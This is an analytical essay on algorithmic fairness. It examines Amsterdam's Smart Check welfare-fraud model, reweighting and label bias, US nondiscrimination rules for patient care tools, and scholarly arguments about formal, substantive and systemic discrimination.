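Amsterdam began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or make a home visit. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first screening and hoped it would flag fewer people and be right more often.

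The model used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects a score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 would go to the investigators.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that staff could interpret this term subjectively. The data also had a selective-labels problem, since they covered only people whom officials had already decided to investigate. More than half of these people were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the city's welfare population.

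### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the city's original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |

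The model was wrong about 40 per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged and 33 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. If fairness requires a flag to be equally reliable for both groups, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, although it looks biased against non-Dutch applicants when these error rates are ignored.

The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought that comparing the reliability of flags focused too narrowly on efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it doesn't follow from the figures in the table.

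The verdict reverses because the groups have different base rates. Lighthouse Reports does not list these rates alongside the other figures, but they follow from the table. Let p be the share of a group with the "investigation-worthy" label, FP the number of people wrongly flagged and TN the number correctly left alone. Then

$$1 - p = \frac{\text{FP}/\text{total}}{\text{FP}/(\text{FP}+\text{TN})}.$$

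The ratio for non-Dutch applicants is 17.68/43.88, or 0.40, which leaves about 60 per cent with the label. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70/25.86, or 0.53, which leaves about 47 per cent.

The methodology doesn't name the dataset behind these figures, and the evidence about which one it was is mixed. Rates of 60 and 47 per cent resemble those in the training data and would be very high for ordinary applications. But 17.68 is 1.29 times 13.70, which is close to the 30 per cent gap the city found when it later tried the model on newer applications. It is therefore safer to use the figures to illustrate how the measures conflict than to estimate how often Amsterdam's applicants make mistakes.

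### Whether the gap in the records was real

Non-Dutch applicants may really have made more errors, perhaps because people who have lived abroad have more complicated paperwork. Or investigators may have been quicker to mark these applicants' cases as worth investigating, in which case the 60 per cent is too high and the assessment of the model changes again.

Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 53. According to the labels, 35 of those flags were right and 18 were wrong. If the true rate was 47 per cent, as in the Dutch records, then 13 of the 60 positive labels were mistakes. If only four of the 13 mislabelled applicants were flagged, 22 of the 53 flags were wrong, or 42 per cent, and non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure in the table. More than four were probably flagged, because the model flagged 59 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants with a positive label.

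Caseworkers could also have created the gap by sending Dutch applicants to the investigators on weaker suspicion. The Dutch cases in the training data would then include more people who had done nothing wrong, even if every label was correct. There is some evidence for this. When the city checked its caseworkers, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The first model showed the opposite pattern when the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and experts reinvestigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

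Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal could produce this mirror image. Neither account of Smart Check tests this explanation, and biased labels could also have contributed. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the city's choice did not depend on finding out which was right.

To find out, the city could have given investigators a written definition of an error and a random sample of applications from both groups, with names and nationalities removed. If the gap had then disappeared, the original labels or the choice of cases would have been the likely cause. A second investigator could have judged the same files independently to show how much the labels depended on the investigator.

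### How reweighting changes a model

The city used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training but leaves the labels alone. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each case the weight

$$W = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}.$$

The weight is the share of people who would have a given combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. In their example, half of ten job applicants are women and six of the ten were successful, so successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent, of applicants if sex made no difference. They actually make up 20 per cent, so each successful woman gets a weight of 1.5.

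The same formula can be applied to 100 non-Dutch and 100 Dutch cases with the rates derived above. (The city weighted by Western and non-Western nationality, so its actual weights would have been different.)

| Cases | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch, worth investigating | 60 | 0.89 | 53.5 |
| Non-Dutch, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.16 | 46.5 |
| Dutch, worth investigating | 47 | 1.14 | 53.5 |
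| Dutch, not worth investigating | 53 | 0.88 | 46.5 |

After weighting, 53.5 per cent of each group has the label. During training, a mistake about a non-Dutch applicant who did nothing wrong counts for more than the same mistake about a Dutch applicant. Reweighting therefore assumes that a gap in the records comes from measurement and not from a difference between the groups, which Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal".

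In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong by simulating 3,000 datasets with labels that were correct by construction. In one setting, a minority group making up a fifth of the population had the outcome more often than the majority, 13.5 per cent against 10. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' false negative rates from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. About three-quarters of this narrowing came from the model missing more cases in the minority, where the false negative rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent. That is 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase.

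For a logistic regression that includes group as a feature, Ionescu and colleagues give the size of the change. Reweighting shifts the log-odds of everyone in group g by

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) - \text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid g),$$

where Y = 1 means having the label and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With the rates in the table, this is about +0.26 for Dutch applicants and −0.27 for non-Dutch ones. A Dutch applicant's score would rise from 0.52 to 0.58, which crosses the city's threshold of 0.56, and a non-Dutch applicant's would fall from 0.58 to 0.51. If the recorded gap came from biased labelling, this corrects a mistake. If it was real, investigators would now visit the wrong person.

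Ionescu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in predicting postnatal depression. If a minority group really has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighting makes a model miss more of them. If doctors screen the group less and so record too few cases, reweighting may partly correct for the undercount.

Smart Check did not use nationality as a feature, so reweighting could affect its scores only through features related to nationality. If non-Western applicants more often had several addresses on file, for example, reweighting would reduce how much extra addresses raised a score. This would lower the scores of everyone with several addresses, including Dutch applicants. Such side effects are hard to predict, particularly for groups that nobody is monitoring.

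### Results before the pilot

The correction worked by the city's chosen measure, as the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating.

Other gaps got worse. Flags had already been wrong more often for Dutch applicants, and that difference grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also widened. The city had not checked parenthood, and Lighthouse Reports found the problem in its own analysis. A model that became more accurate could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overgeneralises when it concludes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. But reweighting doesn't give a model any new information about applicants.

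Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied such corrections for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university's magazine, Cursor, she points out that there are countless ways to make a number equal between groups, many of which have little to do with the reason for wanting equality. Amsterdam could have met its own standard without helping any non-Dutch applicants, by flagging seven more of every 100 Dutch applicants at random. In the original figures, this would have produced about four more wrong flags, enough to match the non-Dutch share.

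### The 2023 pilot

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and its flags now had consequences. The pilot ran for part of the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The model increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. In November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs told the council that he was stopping the pilot.

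The comparison with caseworkers is inexact. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article, however, says a human also reviewed each application. If caseworkers did screen the same files separately, their decisions would be the best available evidence of whether the model or a change in the applicants caused the poor results.

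*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists the system as "out of use". But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes among the system's advantages that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

Nobody has established why the pilot went wrong. The threshold is the best-supported explanation for the excess of flags. The model had learned from data in which more than half of cases were worth investigating, and it then scored a population in which far fewer were. Suppose the training rate was 50 per cent and the real one 7 per cent, and that the two kinds of case otherwise looked the same in both datasets. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. The odds among ordinary applicants would be

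$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096,$$

or a chance of about 9 per cent. An applicant just above the threshold would then have done nothing wrong about nine times out of ten. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. That would reduce the number of flags, but it is not obvious that it would have balanced the errors between women and men or between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

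The reweighting may have overcorrected. The weights came from past investigations, and a correction that balanced the errors in those cases could easily be too large for new ones. But the city had not reweighted for gender, so the change from bias against men to bias against women would have to be a side effect. The people who applied for welfare in 2023 may also have differed from those who applied in 2021, during the pandemic. Investigators in the pilot may also have labelled cases differently, because they were handling live cases and knew that the model had flagged them.

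The gender gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Women would have been wrongly flagged about 22 per cent more often, but the z-score is only 1.4, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the same proportional difference would have a z-score of 2.8 and be hard to attribute to chance. The city was right to take the result seriously either way, but one short pilot is weak evidence of a stable bias against women.

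Some staff wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model. The extra time would have helped most if they had used it to check how reliable the labels were.

### Objections to the system and to stopping it

The most persistent opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. Its criticism led the designers to drop some variables, including age, and the city credits it with "valuable input" on its website Open Research Amsterdam. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

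The arithmetic of rare events supports the council's concern. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 970. It would flag 121 applicants, 97 of them innocent. Smart Check looked for errors of all kinds, not only fraud, so a smaller share of its flags could have been wrong.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the correction. He warned that reweighting by nationality could, for example, leave a bias against migrant women, and that correcting that bias could leave another against migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. He also thought it wrong in principle to judge people by such predictions.

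Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uncomfortable with the decision to stop. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Berkers called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", which has its own biases. The city executive had made a similar argument about algorithms in general that October, in its reply to the regional audit office. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), it wrote that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and that a well-designed algorithm can reduce bias.

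Berkers is right that ending the pilot did not make the welfare office fair. Members of the Participation Council did not claim that it would, and Anke van der Vliet, one of the longest-serving, told reporters that they had always called the existing process discriminatory. But his argument is a weak reason to keep this model, which flagged more people in the pilot and wrongly flagged the same groups more often. It better supports correcting the caseworkers' decisions too, for instance by having a second person review a random sample of files. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

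### Correcting the label instead

Obermeyer and colleagues could correct the health-risk algorithm by changing its label because they had a second measurement of patients' needs. Amsterdam's labels showed a gap between groups, but the city had no independent evidence of who had made an error. Reweighting removed the gap from the training data without establishing whether it reflected a real difference in errors.

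The new label removed most of the measured bias in an experiment on existing records. Smart Check also looked good in tests before the pilot, so this is not a fair comparison of the two methods. The experiment could not show how a revised score would perform with new patients once hospitals had used it to decide who got extra care. A hospital that adopted a revised score would still need to check whether patients from different groups with the same score were equally sick, ideally using a measure of health that had not gone into the label.

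A welfare office could try to improve its label by checking applicants at random and recording how much each had wrongly claimed, much as the US tax agency does in its research audits. This would be expensive and intrusive. The office would have to check roughly 2,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 7 and 9 per cent, and most of those people would have done nothing wrong. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which avoided selective labels but put everyone through the kind of investigation that Smart Check was meant to spare people.

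### The US rule on patient care decision tools

Since the health-risk study, American regulators have made hospitals partly responsible for the tools they use. A 2024 federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". It also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that carry such a risk, according to a summary by the law firm Manatt, *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. These tools include those used for risk assessment and eligibility, so the rule very likely covers a score that selects patients for extra care. The rule was issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics in health programmes that receive federal money.

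In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of those regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) issued a notice about the ruling in June 2026. PRIA's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*, a summary of the notice, reports that the other provisions remain in force, which would include 92.210.

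A change the following month may matter more for racial bias. HHS ended disparate-impact liability in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits race discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, reports that the department issued the change without inviting public comment and that it took effect immediately. The change's effect on decision tools is uncertain, because 92.210 belongs to the Section 1557 regulations, not the Title VI ones. The developers of the health-risk algorithm left race out and chose to predict cost for ordinary business reasons. If the law reached only intentional discrimination, proof that Black patients were sicker at the same score might not be enough to make a hospital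 change its tool.

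## The arguments for and against separating an inference from its origins

Disparate-impact law lets a court look beyond how a hospital treats the patients it sees. Scholars disagree about how far an analyst should similarly look beyond an algorithm's score. The disagreement over the health-risk algorithm began in the same issue of *Science* that published the study.

### Who caused the spending gap

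That issue included a commentary by Ruha Benjamin of Princeton University, *Assessing risk, automating racism* (Benjamin, 2019). She praised the researchers for finding the exact mechanism behind the bias, but thought their wording hid who had caused the gap in spending.

The study described Black patients as costing less than White patients with the same illnesses. Benjamin replies that they "do not 'cost less,' so much as they are valued less". The researchers also mentioned Black patients' lower trust in doctors, and she answers that the medical system is not trustworthy enough. She points out that the usual name for the Tuskegee syphilis study leaves out the US Public Health Service, which ran it. These different wordings suggest different remedies. A hospital might send patients leaflets about check-ups if it thinks they lack trust, but it has to change what its doctors do if it thinks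 the doctors have treated patients badly.

Benjamin also imagines that Johns Hopkins Hospital had used a cost-based risk tool in 1951, when Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, arrived with pain and bleeding. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the tool underestimates how much attention she needs. Staff send her home, and by the time she returns her cancer is too advanced to treat. The real Lacks also died, after the hospital admitted her to a segregated ward. In the imagined version, segregation still affects her care even if nobody mentions race.

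Benjamin wants analysts to move from assessing individuals' risk to evaluating how institutions produce it. This needn't involve less mathematics. Analysts could use the same records used to find the $1,801 spending gap to calculate how much each clinic spends on Black and White patients with the same illnesses, and then score the clinics instead of the patients.

Simple arithmetic supports her view that a better label leaves much of the problem in place. Suppose again that the health system delivers a dollar of care for each dollar of need in group A, but only 80 cents in group B. If the hospital switches its label from cost to need, it can rank patients from both groups correctly but automatically enrols only the top 3 per cent. Nearly everyone else in group B still gets 80 cents of care for each dollar of need. If the health system closed the gap in care instead, cost would reflect need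 equally well in both groups, so even ranking patients by cost would treat the groups alike.

Her explanation of the gap, structural and interpersonal racism, is harder to confirm. The trial that assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors is good evidence that the doctor matters, but nobody has separated the effect of doctors' conduct from that of poverty. Although "structural racism" could cover both, a hospital choosing between retraining its doctors and running a bus service for patients needs to know which matters more.

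Obermeyer and colleagues can reply that a company can improve its product before hospitals treat patients equally. When they worked with the manufacturer to change the label, the measured bias fell by 84 per cent, although doctors' behaviour had stayed the same. This is strong evidence that label bias can be fixed when a better label exists. The same fix is less promising for COMPAS, because nobody has a record of who actually reoffended.

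### Errors of abstraction

Computer scientists learn early to describe a program by its inputs and outputs, and to ignore where the inputs came from. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit, called abstraction, leads to mistakes when the aim is fairness. They hold that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as criminal justice, and that a program is only one part of such a system.

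Suppose a risk tool recommends detaining 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants. A judge overrides the tool and releases 3 of those Black defendants and 12 of those white defendants, so she detains 27 Black defendants and 18 white ones. An audit of the tool would show equal selection rates, although the court detains Black defendants one and a half times as often as white defendants. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap.

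The portability trap arises because a developer can use much the same code to predict loan defaults, reoffending or job performance. A fairness method that assumes the groups are alike may suit one of these settings but not another, and even two courts in the same country may have different problems.

The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. An employer can legally fire someone for poor work, but not for her race. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a measure based only on outcomes doesn't capture the difference. The four-fifths rule has a similar limit, since in American law it is only the first step. The employer can then argue that its test is related to the job, and the applicant can argue that a less discriminatory test would work as well.

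The remaining two traps are overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of people around it and assuming that the best solution must involve technology. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* also warns against the second.

These are good objections to narrow audits but weaker objections to mathematics. Selbst and colleagues want developers to include judges and institutions in their models, and anyone with records of the judge's decisions can calculate the gap between 27 and 18. Testing the tool alone is still useful, just as a mechanic can usefully test a car's brakes without knowing who will drive it, but it can't support a claim that the court is fair.

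Studying more of the process also changes what researchers find. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants to a job offer. The review found substantial additional discrimination after the interview invitation, which the other studies had missed.

Even a test of one component can depend on how people use that component. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80 per cent confidence, while the company recommended 99 per cent for public safety. The ACLU answered that 80 per cent was the default setting. To decide which test mattered, both sides had to know which setting police departments use, and they could not learn that by rerunning the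 software.

### Formal and substantive fairness

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, accepts that analysts can measure whether a decision treats like cases alike, but thinks this is often the wrong thing to measure. He borrows the distinction between formal and substantive equality from law and philosophy. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard, using only their characteristics at the moment of decision. Substantive equality means removing the social hierarchies that give people unequal advantages before that moment. A college that judges all applicants by their grades and test scores satisfies formal equality, even if some of them went to much worse schools.

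Green argues that the conflict between fairness measures looks inescapable only because researchers confine their analysis to the decision itself. He proposes looking beyond it, to reforms that reduce the inequalities that exist before the decision and reforms that reduce the harm that unfavourable decisions cause.

In the welfare office example, the score wrongly flagged a larger share of blameless households in group A because the office had overpaid 50 households there and only 40 in group B. Suppose group A makes more mistakes because many of its members can't easily read the application form. If the office translated the form and overpayments in group A fell to 40, the base rates would be equal and the measures would no longer have to conflict. The office could also replace home visits with a letter asking for a missing document, which would leave the gap in wrong flags but make each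 wrong flag much less harmful.

Neither reform contradicts the theorem. Translating the form makes use of equal base rates, one of the theorem's two exceptions, and sending letters makes the conflict less important. Green's approach is most convincing when an institution controls the conditions that produce the difference, as the welfare office controls its form. A judge can't improve the schools that defendants attended, and she has to decide today whom to release, so she still has to choose which measure to use.

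Green also describes a dilemma in which reformers either adopt an algorithm that looks fair or reject it and keep the existing process. Amsterdam was in roughly this position when it abandoned Smart Check and went back to its caseworkers. A simpler application process or a less intrusive investigation might have helped applicants under either system.

In American law, Green associates the ban on disparate treatment with formal equality and disparate-impact law partly with substantive equality. The US health department moved its Title VI rules towards formal equality when it ended disparate-impact liability under them.

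### Whether race and sex are separable traits

All these measures require a data column listing each person's group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that researchers misunderstand what that column records, often treating sex or race as a trait that a person simply has, like a shoe size, and that causes other things to happen to her.

Their main example is a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but within each department the rates were roughly equal. Women had applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. Researchers often analyse this with a diagram that has one arrow from sex to admission and a second path from sex through department to admission. The first arrow represents the direct effect of sex, which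 many researchers equate with discrimination. To calculate it, they imagine changing an applicant's sex while keeping the department the same.

This method assumes modularity, meaning that one arrow can change while the rest of the diagram stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the assumption fails for social categories. They compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. If a diagram treated them as effects of being Catholic, an analyst could imagine all Catholics attending synagogue on Saturdays instead and calculate the remaining effect of being Catholic, but it's unclear what would be left to measure. They argue that a society's association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what it means to be a man or a woman there.

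They support this with an example about earlobes. If an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, she is being irrational and unkind. But people with attached earlobes don't face similar treatment elsewhere, so her behaviour lacks what makes sex discrimination a special kind of wrong. If teachers, parents and employers all began steering these people away from mathematics, earlobes would become a category the law had reason to protect. The wider pattern makes the officer's decision discriminatory, but analysts remove that pattern when they isolate the direct effect.

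*Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) argues that racial classification is embedded in state institutions, and that researchers pay little attention to how people get their group labels. ProPublica, for example, got the race of the defendants it studied from a sheriff's office. *Racializing Algorithms*, a law review article, argues that both sides in legal debates about whether risk tools may consider race wrongly treat it as a fixed fact that exists before the law deals with it. The article rejects the idea that adjusting the tools and abolishing them are the only options.

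Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept some tests that change one detail. For example, someone could easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but never goes to Mass, and see what happens. Their argument is about how to interpret the result. When the triage models gave more urgent care to a patient described as Black, the researchers had measured what that word signals to models trained on human writing, not the effect of race apart from society. The result is still useful to a hospital, which can object to the difference without settling what race is.

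The argument casts more doubt on a finding of no difference. A university could treat male and female applicants to each department identically and still put most of its places in subjects that women have long been told are not for them. Whether that is discrimination depends on a moral view about what universities owe their applicants, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't supply one. They also don't give a rule for deciding which facts are part of a category and which are effects of it. Without such a rule, an analyst could struggle to distinguish a university that turns women away from one that few women apply to, though the two problems need different remedies. Analysts therefore have a practical reason to keep separating direct from indirect effects, even if the separation is partly artificial.

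### Why an algorithm may be easier to question than a manager

The case for technical analysis looks better when the alternative is a human decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination by people is very hard to prove. A manager accused of rejecting a woman because of her sex may lie, or may not know his own reasons. They cite an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each résumé. (One of the authors, Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on the health study.)

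With an algorithm, an investigator can find out what outcome the developers chose to predict, which facts the program used and which past cases it learned from. She can change an applicant's qualifications and see whether the score changes, or retrain the program with a different outcome and compare the results. Suppose a company says it trained its program to predict punctuality because it values punctuality most. If ten years of its performance reviews barely mention punctuality, the investigator has reason to doubt that explanation.

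An algorithm can also expose bias in the people it imitates. If a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions and the program mostly recommends men, the managers may have been favouring men. Kleinberg and colleagues think the company would be wrong to drop the program and return to the same managers. It could instead train a new program to predict how well people work once hired.

They also estimate, from New York City records, that a model could reduce the number of defendants in jail by 42 per cent with no increase in missed court dates. Black and Hispanic people, who make up about nine in ten of those in jail, would benefit most. The estimate assumes that courts follow the model, which is the kind of assumption criticised as the framing trap.

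Kleinberg and colleagues divide the average difference between two groups' scores into four parts:

$$S = T + (L - T) + (P - L) + (S - P).$$

Each letter stands for a gap, the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's. T is the gap in how well applicants would really perform, and L is the gap in the outcome the developers chose to predict. P is the gap in the ideal prediction of that outcome from the limited facts the developers have about each applicant. S is the gap in the scores the program gives after learning from past cases.

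With invented numbers, a hiring program might look like this:

| What the gap is measured in | Average gap between groups | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| True performance (T) | 4 points | 4, from unequal opportunities |
| Supervisors' ratings (L) | 10 points | 6, from the choice of outcome |
| Ideal prediction from the application (P) | 11 points | 1, from the limited facts |
| The program's actual scores (S) | 13 points | 2, from training |

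If every row were known, a court could see that the developers' choices account for 9 of the 13 points. But the employer's files contain only the supervisors' ratings and the program's scores. The true gap could be 10 points, in which case the ratings add no bias, or zero, in which case bias in the ratings accounts for all 10. The hospital has the same problem because its file is consistent with two possible histories.

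Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If women do worse at a company because their colleagues are hostile, a program will predict that women do worse, but it can't show what would happen if the company changed. The benefits also depend on rules that make companies keep their data and let others examine it. Without such rules, Kleinberg and colleagues think discrimination could become even harder to detect. The health study, for example, relied on unusual access to a company's algorithm.

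Their argument is therefore strongest as a comparison between algorithms and human decision-makers. An investigator can usually learn more about a well-documented algorithm than about a manager's six-second glance at a résumé, even if she can't learn everything she needs.

### Whether the origin of a claim bears on its truth

A defender of the separability claim could object that all this history is irrelevant. The chemist August Kekulé said he had thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its tail. A dream is poor evidence about chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, which is the evidence for it. On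 this view, an analyst should check whether a score's predictions come true and need not study its history.

The objection holds against one common argument, which infers that a score is biased because the institution behind it is biased. A prejudiced doctor can still record a patient's blood pressure correctly. Rambachan and Roth's reversal result shows that biased searches can produce a model that favours the group the police searched too often. Knowing that an institution discriminated therefore doesn't establish the direction or size of the bias.

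People use the same cost-prediction score to make two different claims about a patient. The first is that she will cost $8,000 next year, which anyone can check against the bills. The second is that she needs less care than a patient with a higher score. The bills support this only if the health system spends about the same on equally sick people, so judging the second claim requires knowing how the bills came about.

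A thermometer beside a radiator might accurately read 28 degrees for the air around it while the rest of the room is colder. Citing the radiator as a reason to think the room is colder is not a fallacy, because the thermometer's position is evidence about what it measures. Similarly, the fact that a clinic sends some patients away is evidence about what medical bills measure. In Reichenbach's terms, this history belongs to justification, because the inference from cost to need relies on it.

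The developers' reasons for choosing cost as a measure of need do belong to discovery. They may have chosen it because the data were cheap or because an executive suggested it. These reasons might make an auditor suspicious, but they do not affect how well cost measures need.

How much the history matters also depends on what other evidence an analyst has. If researchers gave a sound medical test to a random sample of patients, they could compare the algorithm's scores with the test results, and would have little need to study the hospital's past to find out whether the scores were biased. That history would still help the hospital decide what to change. History is most valuable when nobody has measured what the algorithm is meant to predict, as with undetected crime.

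Sometimes, though, a record is accurate and the injustice lies in the facts it records. Kleinberg and colleagues separate data that mismeasure people from data that correctly record an unequal world. If a student scores badly in mathematics because her school had no mathematics teacher, the test may correctly show that she hasn't learned algebra. The inference's origin doesn't make it false. But a college can't decide whether to hold the result against her or offer her an algebra course just by checking the test's accuracy.

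### A measure of systemic discrimination

Economists have tried to bring some of this history into the mathematics. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) measures how discrimination in earlier decisions affects a later one, and defines three quantities. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats two people with otherwise identical files differently because of their group. Total discrimination is the difference in treatment between people who were equally qualified at some earlier starting point. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that comes from decisions other than the one under study.

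If μ is a group's average treatment and y₀ is the qualification people start with, then

$$\text{total} = \mu(y_0, w) - \mu(y_0, b), \qquad \text{systemic} = \mu(y_0, w) - \tilde{\mu}(y_0, b).$$

The letters w and b stand for the two groups, and μ̃ is how group b would be treated if the decision-maker applied group w's rule to it.

In one example, a nurse records each patient's history and rates their risk of bowel cancer as low, medium or high. A doctor sees the rating and decides whether to recommend screening. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black patients tell the nurse the same things, but the nurse takes the Black patients' answers less seriously. The doctor then recommends screening for white patients rated medium or high, but for Black patients only if they are rated high.

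| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low | 50 | 60 |
| Rated medium | 20 | 20 |
| Rated high | 30 | 20 |
| Recommended for screening | 50 | 20 |
| Recommended if the doctor used the white patients' rule | 50 | 40 |

Total discrimination is 50 − 20, or 30 percentage points. If the doctor used the same rule for everyone, they would still recommend screening for 10 fewer Black patients because of the nurse's ratings, so 10 points are systemic and the other 20 are direct. Under that single rule, a test that compared patients with identical ratings would find no discrimination, even though the 10 systemic points would remain.

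Biased ratings don't always have this effect. If the nurse had rated 30 Black patients medium and 20 high, the doctor's single rule would select 50 from each group, so the nurse's bias wouldn't change who got screened.

In the first of two experiments using the method, Bohren and colleagues sent applications from fictional people to companies in the car industry. Among applicants with no experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was 4 points. But a previous job raised an applicant's chances by 10 points, and white applicants would have found it easier to get one. About half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring was therefore systemic. A standard experiment with equally experienced applicants would have missed that half.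 The estimate also relies on a survey of hiring managers about how often a callback leads to a job.

In the second experiment, a language model wrote recommendation letters for fictional applicants. The researchers then showed hiring managers three groups of applicants: men with letters written for men, women with those same letters, and women with letters written for women. Managers assigned the men wages 21 per cent higher than the women with letters written for women. Nearly all the discrimination came from the letters, and the difference was no longer significant when men and women had the same ones.

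An earlier version of the paper suggests that knowing about past discrimination may not be enough to change a decision. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) told hiring managers that discrimination had reduced Black applicants' work experience, and described the study that had found this. The managers still rated Black applicants about a fifth of a standard deviation below white applicants, mostly because the Black applicants had shorter work histories.

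These improve on a test of one decision because they show where a change would help most. For instance, the car companies could help experienced Black applicants a lot by treating inexperienced ones fairly.

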